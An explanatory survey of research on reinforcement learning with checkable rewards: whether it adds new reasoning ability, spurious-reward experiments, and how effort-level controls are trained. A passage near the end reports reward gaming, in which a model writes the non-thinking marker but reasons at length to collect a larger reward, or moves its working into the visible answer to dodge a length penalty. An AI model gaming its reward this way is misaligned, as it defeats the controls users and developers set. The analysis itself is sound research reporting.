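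The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the AIME. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

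A small example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem in 30% of its attempts and the hard problem in 2%. Training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 2% to zero. A model that succeeds with probability p solves a problem at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives these averages over the two problems:

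| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the hard problem at all.

Training can destroy a rare success because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every rollout fails, while updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters. In a group of eight rollouts, the base model has an 85% chance of failing the hard problem every time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a simplified model in which training settles on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this kind of training.) This simplified model predicts that the losses will fall mainly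 on problems the base model solves occasionally, since there is little to lose on problems it can't solve.

Yue and colleagues also found that the AIME problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. On the only two problems they checked, the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. But a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that it had learned something new from its teacher.

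They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might change the result. They also acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. A claim that the base model already has an ability therefore means little without a realistic limit on k, the number of attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

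Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. This matters for the AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the exam took place after the base model's training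 data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. In a large group, the mean reward is 0.26. The average advantage is then +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The argument assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often, which can fail if the model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers.

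In practice, the training favors sound reasoning but doesn't guarantee it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came from flawed reasoning. GRPO can't correct such reasoning once every answer in a group is right. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough.

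Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models solved, and found that the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

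Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each chain and checked some of its verdicts by hand. But the judge was distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1, so it may give higher ratings to reasoning written in the style of a trained model. They also compared only one pair of models.

### Problems the base model never solved

Mingjie Liu and colleagues offered a more direct reply in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems its base model couldn't, even with many attempts. They suggested that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and had often trained on a single subject, such as mathematics. According to Wen and colleagues, however, *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

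During a single training run, a model can become able to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, both on the kind of mathematics used for training and on a separate benchmark. But as training went on, losses on other problems offset more and more of this gain.

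A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the problems that seemed new in the first test may therefore be ones the base model could already solve, but only rarely.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a trillion-parameter model directly from its base version. Pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Comparing only the beginning and end of a run would not show that pass@1024 had leveled off.

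The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what training the model has already had. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved during pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text. Applying it directly to these copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1, probably because the solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have discovered by trial and error.

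### Reasoning habits in base models

Even if training can produce new solutions, it may depend on habits that the base model already has. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four of them:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
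- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result.

Researchers trained two base models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with about 3 billion parameters, on a number game called Countdown. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of training, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The difference seems to come from their reasoning habits. Before training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal much more often than Llama did. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking, while Llama did little of either throughout. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

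Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by fine-tuning Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. It did as well when all the examples reached wrong answers. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical documents rich in these habits also let Llama match Qwen, while similar documents without them did not.

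These experiments are good evidence that R1-Zero's checking and reconsidering could have developed from habits in its base model. Yue and colleagues also found long, reflective chains of thought among a base model's correct answers to hard AIME problems. But a model with these habits can't necessarily use them to solve problems. Llama still needed reinforcement learning before its backtracking led to a high score, and the training weakened habits that were less useful in Countdown. The habits also don't have to come from pretraining. *SkillFactory* describes a way to teach them before reinforcement learning by rearranging a model's own attempts into training examples.

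### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out existing behavior, it might not need accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several deliberately poor reward signals. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows how much each reward raised the score:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
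|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half the attempts, at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward contained no information about mathematics, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Two other model families, Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, improved little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

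Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's unusual tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that a random reward can strengthen a particular habit because of clipping, GRPO's limit on probability changes. With the limit at 20%, a token with a probability of 90% would have to reach 108% before clipping stopped its increase, which is impossible, so clipping limits increases only for less likely tokens. It can still stop the 90% token's decrease, at 72%. The random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and behavior that was already likely becomes more likely.

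*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found something similar on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models. The poor rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

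Some of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. If it doesn't, the training may have taught it little more than how to respond to a test.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on newly generated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development. Random rewards did little for copies from pretraining, but began to produce large gains when the model entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text.

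Mao and colleagues took two copies of a model, saved at different stages of its training, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. The copy from the end of pretraining gained 2.9 points on average, and the copy from early mid-training gained 13.7. Luck plays a large part, since the best of 16 runs with the mid-training copy raised its score from 13.5% to 57%. But both copies received the same additional training, so the difference in their average gains must come from what they had learned before.

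These results weaken any claim about reinforcement learning that rests on Qwen alone. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that seemed to work with very little information about correct answers, and found that the methods usually failed outside the Qwen family. Both sides of the pass@k dispute have the same problem, because Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models and Wen and colleagues used only Qwen models.

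### Controlling what the base model has seen

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what pretraining data went into commercial models and most open ones, so some researchers have trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems and trained a model with 100 million parameters on those that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But when the model was trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on even longer ones. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't help. A solution counted only if every step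 was correct, so lucky answers can't explain the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining data contained a particular kind of story. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve long problems set in that kind of story when simple examples of it made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent. They conclude that the two sides were studying different cases. Standard mathematics and code are so common in pretraining that reinforcement learning has little to add, but it can add new ability on less familiar tasks.

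Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could see what the new solutions consisted of. They trained a model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The hard problems needed more steps than would fit within a 256-token limit.

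The base model solved only 17.5% of a set of test problems even with 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and it reused them on new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task that involves simplifying logic circuits. The token limit somewhat exaggerates the result, since the base model already knew every individual rule and might have solved more problems with a higher limit.

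*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds new solutions by making their individual steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. One could say that training created the ability to solve the problem or that it only strengthened skills the model already had, but in a case like this the disagreement is mostly about words.

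### AI proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. The proofs did not exist before, so the systems could not have copied them from their training data. This is strong evidence that current AI can do more than repeat known solutions.

The discovery of new proofs doesn't settle how much reinforcement learning contributed. A base model can give some small probability to a new proof, just as it can to a new sentence. The systems that found these proofs also had better base models than those in the pass@k studies, and may have benefited from tools, distillation or a very large number of attempts. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts. If the base model's chance of success on a long proof is one in many billions, that comparison would show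 a large practical difference, even if the base model could have written every step.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Training on checkable tasks is more valuable if the improvement carries over to work that a program can't check, such as giving advice or writing essays. The evidence for transfer among checkable tasks is fairly good. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model trained only by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks improved on six other programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points.

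Transfer to more distant subjects is harder to measure because a model may score better by learning to state its answer in a form that the scoring program recognizes. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) pools 46 comparisons and attributes 82% of the improvement outside the training subject to answer format. The share may differ for larger models.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on checkable tasks with training on open-ended ones. One version of a model was trained on mathematics with checked answers, and another on chat requests, with rewards from a neural network that judged the quality of responses without access to correct answers. The mathematics version scored 79.8% on MATH-500, and the chat version scored 79.2%. Both gained about 24 points on a programming benchmark, though the mathematics training included almost no programming.

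The chat and mathematics versions differed much more on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, where they scored 77.0 and 62.8 respectively after adjustment for length and formatting. Good results on checkable tasks are therefore a poor predictor of the quality of open-ended responses.

Chat training improved the mathematics scores as much as training on mathematics did, which is hard to explain unless much of the ability was already in the base model. Chat training is less likely to match mathematics training on problems that require long combinations of steps the model has rarely practiced. The chat version did fall behind on the AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the comparison.

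## How one model is trained to think more or less on request

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks shapes how long a model reasons by default. An effort setting requires the same parameters to produce either a short or a long chain of thought for the same question, depending on the requested level. Developers usually achieve this by including the level in the model's input and rewarding different behavior at different levels.

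In Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that Claude models receive the effort level alongside the user's prompt and learned during training how to behave at each level. The model's parameters are the same whichever level the user picks.

With open models, anyone can read the text that sets the reasoning level. OpenAI's gpt-oss models respond to a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions. The level can be low, medium or high. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a higher level lengthens the average chain of thought, and gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the 2025 AIME at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. OpenAI used reinforcement learning similar to that behind its o3 model, but it does not explain what it rewarded at each level. *Where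 Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) prints the prompts that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives in its thinking mode. They begin with "Reasoning Effort: 75", even when the user writes no system message.

A model has to learn what such a line means. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1, which had no such training, could not control the length of its reasoning. In *e1* (2025), Kleinman, Trager and colleagues added a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort" to mathematics problems. At the start of training, the model wrote about the same amount and was about equally accurate whatever the percentage. Differences appeared only as reinforcement learning went on.

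### A fixed price for tokens

The rewards used to train most effort settings build on a simpler tool, the length penalty. Kleinman and colleagues write the general idea as maximizing the average of R − λT, where R is the task reward, T is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. Under this reward, a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one.

Penalties of this kind shorten reasoning but sometimes reduce accuracy. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons at length and a version that its developers trained to reason briefly, using a length penalty and other methods. The long version scored 77.5 on the AIME and the short one 60.8. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares several ways of shortening reasoning, including one called DLER. On the benchmark with the lowest scores, a DLER model scored 35.6% with an average of 3,288 tokens,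 while a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 44.7% with 12,540. On an easier benchmark, the DLER model scored 91.4% and the GRPO model 90.3%, and the DLER model used less than a third as many tokens. A mild penalty may not reduce accuracy. Apriel-Reasoner's responses became shorter and more accurate when its developers penalized only those close to the token limit.

A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward most on hard problems, because they need longer solutions. If the penalty is 0.04 per 1,000 tokens and the reward for a correct answer is 1, a 2,000-token solution loses 0.08 and a 20,000-token solution loses 0.8. Developers can adjust the penalty during training. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small model from Nvidia, they alternately tightened and loosened the penalties, which improved accuracy while keeping responses fairly short. But the finished model still has a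 single balance between accuracy and length, and users can't ask for a different one.

### A price that depends on the request

DeepSeek has published the fullest recipe for an adjustable model. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the price of a token depends on a number in the prompt. The system message starts with the line "Reasoning Effort: {effort} (range 1-100; higher values request more thorough reasoning)", with a number in place of the word in braces. Training then works as follows:

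1. For each training question, the model writes several responses at each of a limited number of effort levels.
2. The training procedure scores each response and deducts a length penalty, which depends on the number of reasoning tokens and on the effort level.
3. Responses to the same question at the same level form a subgroup. The procedure subtracts the subgroup's mean reward from each response's reward to get its advantage.
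4. The procedure then updates the model as in ordinary GRPO.

The penalty for a response with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort b is:

penalty = min( C , k(b) ℓ / L )

k(b) = k₀ exp( −(b − b_min) / τ )

- L is a reference length, so k(b) is the price of L tokens.
- k₀ is the price at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training.
- τ determines how fast the price falls. Each time effort rises by τ, the price drops to about 37% of its previous value.
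- C is a cap on the deduction.

A larger k₀ encourages shorter reasoning at every level, and a smaller τ tends to make the levels differ more. The cap keeps the penalty from outweighing the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and C is less than 1, a correct response of any length scores higher than a wrong one.

DeepSeek does not give values for these constants, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose k₀ is 0.4, b_min and τ are both 25, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, and no response reaches the cap. The model can solve a problem with a quick approach that takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, or with a careful one that takes 12,000 tokens and succeeds 75% of the time. At effort 25, the quick approach has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the careful one has 0.75 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.27. At higher levels, the order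 reverses:

| Effort | Price of 10,000 tokens | Expected reward, quick approach | Expected reward, careful approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The careful approach becomes the better choice once effort reaches about 44. Training therefore favors the quick approach after a prompt with effort 25 and the careful one after a prompt with effort 100. The network can use the favored approach in both cases only if its behavior depends on the effort number.

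The table also shows why DeepSeek compares responses only within a subgroup. Even the better approach at effort 25 has a lower expected reward than the worse approach at effort 100. If the procedure pooled all the responses to a question, it would mark down many low-effort ones simply because each token reduces their reward by more.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the push toward short answers weaker at high effort. Suppose every response in a subgroup is correct, half with 4,000 tokens and half with 12,000. At effort 25 the rewards are 0.84 and 0.52, so the advantages are +0.16 and −0.16. At effort 100 the advantages are only +0.008 and −0.008. Standard GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which would turn both pairs into +1 and −1. Whenever the model solved a question every time, the push toward short answers would then be equally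 strong at both levels.

DeepSeek uses the method for single responses and for agent tasks with many rounds of tool use. The training covers only a few effort levels, but the finished model also responds sensibly to values between them. Since September 2026, DeepSeek's commercial service has offered three named levels, which the software translates into numbers:

| Level in DeepSeek's service | Effort value |
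|---|---|
| low | 50 |
| high | 75 |
| max | 100 |

"Low" is therefore the middle of the scale. The model's parameters are public, so people who run it themselves can choose other values.

### Why length should rise steadily with effort

DeepSeek chose an exponential formula for the price so that equal steps in effort would add roughly equal amounts of reasoning. The argument considers a single problem. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that the model solves it after ℓ reasoning tokens. The length with the highest expected reward is the one that maximizes

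p(ℓ) − k(b) ℓ / L

At that length, one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs, so the slope of p equals k(b)/L. DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of further reasoning decays exponentially:

p′(ℓ) ≈ a exp( −ℓ / s )

Here a and s depend on the problem, and a larger s means that extra tokens stay useful for longer. Setting this slope equal to k(b)/L and taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

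ℓ* ≈ s ln( aL / k₀ ) + (s / τ)(b − b_min)

The first term does not depend on effort, and the second rises linearly with it. The rise is linear because the benefit of another token falls to 37% of its previous value every s tokens, and the penalty per token falls by the same factor every τ points of effort. To keep the two equal, the model has to write s more tokens for each additional τ points. If s is 5,000 and τ is 25, raising effort from 50 to 75 adds 5,000 tokens, and so does raising it from 75 to 100.

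If the length penalty fell linearly as effort rose, the effort levels would be spaced much less evenly in length. With the constants from the example, the penalty falls from 0.4 at effort 25 to about 0.02 at effort 100. A linear fall between those values would put only about a fifth of the extra length in the first half of the range, and the rest would come near the top.

The derivation assumes that the benefit of extra tokens decays roughly exponentially over the relevant range, that the best length is greater than zero, and that the penalty is below its cap. Once the penalty reaches its cap, additional tokens add no further penalty and the formula no longer applies. The formula gives the length that the reward favors, which training may not reach. DeepSeek says that actual lengths may differ because the instruction can change how the model approaches a problem, generation is random, agent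 tasks vary in their number of turns, and normalizing rewards within subgroups changes the strength of the training signal.

The measured lengths support part of the argument. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on the 2026 AIME, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems. This difference is consistent with the formula, since the same change in effort adds more tokens when s is larger, and extra reasoning probably stays useful for longer on hard problems.

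However, output length does not seem to grow linearly with effort. DeepSeek reports that raising the effort from 25 to 100 multiplies output tokens by roughly 2.5, and that the model uses less than half of the maximum setting's tokens at efforts of 60 to 80. With linear growth, it would use about 68% at 60 and 84% at 80. Much of the extra length comes near the top of the scale, so the effort number is better understood as a ranking of levels than as a measure of how much the model will write.

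### Separate specialists and borrowed examples

DeepSeek trained its previous generation of models differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). A smaller window discourages long reasoning, as the token limit did in R1-Zero's training.

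DeepSeek then combined the specialists, along with others for particular subjects, into one model by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes a response, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each possible token at each point. Training moves the combined model's probabilities toward the teacher's. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

Markers around the reasoning distinguish the modes. Think Max also has an instruction at the start of the system message, which includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and directs the model to write out every step, alternative and rejected hypothesis. Part of the difference between Think High and Think Max may therefore come from the model following this instruction, as well as from what the specialists learned.

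Unlike this approach, the numerical scale of V4.1-Flash does not need a separate specialist for each level, and it allows values in between. V4.1-Flash also ends its training with on-policy distillation from more than 40 teachers. It evidently still responds to the effort number after this stage, because the finished model wrote more at higher effort in all six combinations of benchmark and agent software that DeepSeek tested.

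To give *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) a low-effort mode, Nvidia included responses that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had written at low effort, which made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples. During reinforcement learning, Nvidia put 2% of the prompts, and later only 1%, in low-effort mode and based the reward for them on both correctness and the number of tokens. These prompts came only from mathematics, science and, at first, competitive programming, but the mode improved on a wide range of benchmarks.

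Later models follow the same pattern, but with a medium level instead of a low one. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about 2.5% of the reinforcement learning prompts used medium effort. In this mode, the model wrote about 2.5 times fewer tokens than in its regular mode and was about 7% less accurate. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia took the initial medium-effort examples from the low-effort mode of another model, Kimi K3, and raised the share of medium-effort prompts to about 4%. Medium effort then used about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the regular mode and was about 9% less accurate.

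These results suggest that obeying an effort level is a fairly general skill that a model can learn from a small amount of data in a few subjects. The experiments with e1 support this, because training on mathematics alone also made the effort percentage work on law-school admission questions and general knowledge. Examples from another model are helpful but not essential, since e1 learned to use the percentage through reinforcement learning alone. When a model is trained on such examples, one company's "medium" can begin as an imitation of another company's "low", so the names of levels are a poor basis for comparing models.

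### What the user has to know in advance

An effort level lets the user state a preference. Other controls require more specific information from the user, such as whether a problem needs reasoning or how many tokens it will take. *ORBIT* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that fix a number of tokens from methods that offer levels relative to what the model would normally do.

The simplest control is a switch that turns reasoning on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) notes that a single distinct token at the start of the reply selects each one. Developers can train a model to use such a switch by giving it examples with and without reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia deleted the reasoning from a random 10% of the fine-tuning examples so that the model also learned to answer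 directly. With a switch, the user has to judge whether a question needs reasoning and can't ask for just a small amount of it.

A token budget is more precise. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, then used software to control how long it reasoned. When the reasoning reached a chosen maximum, the software inserted the marker that ends it, and the model had to answer. To make the model continue, the software blocked that marker and inserted "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

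This method, which Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, can enforce a maximum exactly, but it is less reliable at improving answers. Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two correct answers. The improvement leveled off after six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

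*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy rose with length mostly because cutting the model off early had lowered its accuracy at short lengths. Repeatedly inserting "Wait" had inconsistent effects. For instance, accuracy rose at the fourth insertion and fell at the fifth.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can also have side effects if the model hasn't been trained to answer from unfinished reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the model compensated for a small budget by writing a longer final answer, and sometimes kept reasoning after the software had inserted the closing marker. Nvidia fixed both problems by adding training examples in which the reasoning broke off early. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it shortened 3% of the reasoning traces to various lengths and kept the original answer after each one, so the model learned to give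 a normal answer wherever its reasoning stopped.

Kleinman and colleagues describe L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck in which the user writes a target number of tokens in the prompt and reinforcement learning rewards the model for keeping to it. In one version the model aims for exactly that number, and in the other it treats the number as a maximum. The model sees the target from the start and can adapt its whole approach to it, whereas s1 cuts off the model's thinking without warning.

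Both s1 and L1 require the user to know roughly how much reasoning a problem needs, which is hard to guess. Judging by V4.1-Flash's average lengths, a budget of 20,000 tokens would be ample for most AIME problems, but on MathArena Apex it would be below the average even at effort 25.

### Effort relative to the problem

Kleinman and colleagues designed e1 to remove this requirement. The prompt asks for a percentage of effort, r, and the reward measures each attempt against other attempts at the same problem:

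reward = R if ℓ < r T, and 0 otherwise

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length of the attempt, and T is 2.5 times the average length of the correct attempts. If the correct attempts at a problem average 6,000 tokens, T is 15,000. A correct answer earns its reward only if it takes fewer than 15,000 tokens at 100% effort, 6,000 at 40% or 3,000 at 20%. On a problem where correct attempts average 600 tokens, each limit is ten times lower, and the user doesn't have to estimate any of these numbers.

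The average comes from the 16 attempts the model has just made at that problem and effort level, so the limit changes during training. At 40% effort or below, the limit is no higher than the average, so at least one correct attempt always exceeds it and earns no reward. Shorter attempts become more common, the average falls, and the limit falls with it. The process slows when short attempts stop being correct. It can also stall when the correct attempts are all about equally long, because none of them may be short enough to earn a reward.

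Kleinman and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. At the same accuracy as before training, the models' reasoning was 1.9 to 3.7 times shorter, with the largest reductions in the smaller models. The starting models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and produced similarly long responses, so their reasoning could be shortened a lot. But e1 also used fewer tokens than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the relative limit seems to have helped.

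The model also spends more tokens on harder problems. At 100% effort, a 1.5-billion-parameter version spent only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. Among models of that size with a 4,000-token limit, e1 was more accurate than s1 for a given number of tokens at every effort level. Above 60% effort, it also beat the exact version of L1 and, slightly, the maximum version.

The percentage given in the prompt can differ from the percentage of tokens the model uses. Kleinman and colleagues measured how the two relate on 45 problems and used the result to convert a user's request into the right value of r. After this adjustment, the share of tokens used differed from the requested share by 11% on average.

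The methods ask for different things from the user:

| Method | What the user specifies | What the user needs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's switch | Thinking on or off | Whether the problem needs reasoning |
| s1 | A minimum or maximum number of tokens | How many tokens the problem needs |
| L1 | A target or maximum number of tokens, in the prompt | How many tokens the problem needs |
| e1 | A percentage of effort | How much accuracy is worth compared with cost |
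| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | A number from 1 to 100 | How much accuracy is worth compared with cost |

Users can't predict the cost of a single response as well with a relative effort setting as with a token budget. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super model offers both kinds of control. It accepts a token budget in either its regular or its medium-effort mode, which limits the cost when a problem turns out to be harder than expected.

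### How further training can weaken the control

A model can lose the distinction between its modes if later training rewards only correct answers. Reasoning tends to improve accuracy, so the reward favors it even when the user has asked for none. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning shifted Qwen3-8B toward its thinking mode. A single GRPO update changed the generated text too little to measure reliably but moved the network's internal activity toward that mode.

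*Mid-Think* (2026) reports a similar problem. After reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode, Qwen3 models no longer reliably refrained from reasoning, and they tended to write excessively long responses in the thinking mode. The developers of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt used every reinforcement learning example in both modes, with two non-reasoning samples for each reasoning one. Their aim was to improve accuracy in the non-reasoning mode, but this also gives the model regular practice in both modes.

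A badly designed reward can remove the difference between thinking and non-thinking modes. Some developers train a model to choose for itself whether to think, and give a larger reward for a correct answer in the non-thinking mode. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) points out that if the reward depends only on which marker the model writes, the model can write the non-thinking marker, reason at length anyway and collect the larger reward. One remedy is to set the token limit in the non-thinking mode too low for hidden reasoning to fit. The penalty in V4.1-Flash has a related weakness, since it counts only reasoning tokens. A model could in principle avoid part of the penalty by moving its working into the visible answer, which Nemotron Nano 2 did when its token budget was too small.

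## The effort controls that vendors offer and what each one changes

Customers need some way to ask a trained model for more or less reasoning. Vendors have offered four kinds of control, which differ in who decides how much the model thinks:

| Control | What the customer chooses | Who decides how much the model thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | A name such as low or high | The model, guided by the level |
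| Token budget | A number of reasoning tokens | The model, up to the customer's limit |
| Adaptive thinking | Nothing, or an effort level | The model, separately for each request |
| Automatic routing | Nothing | A separate system that picks the model or mode |

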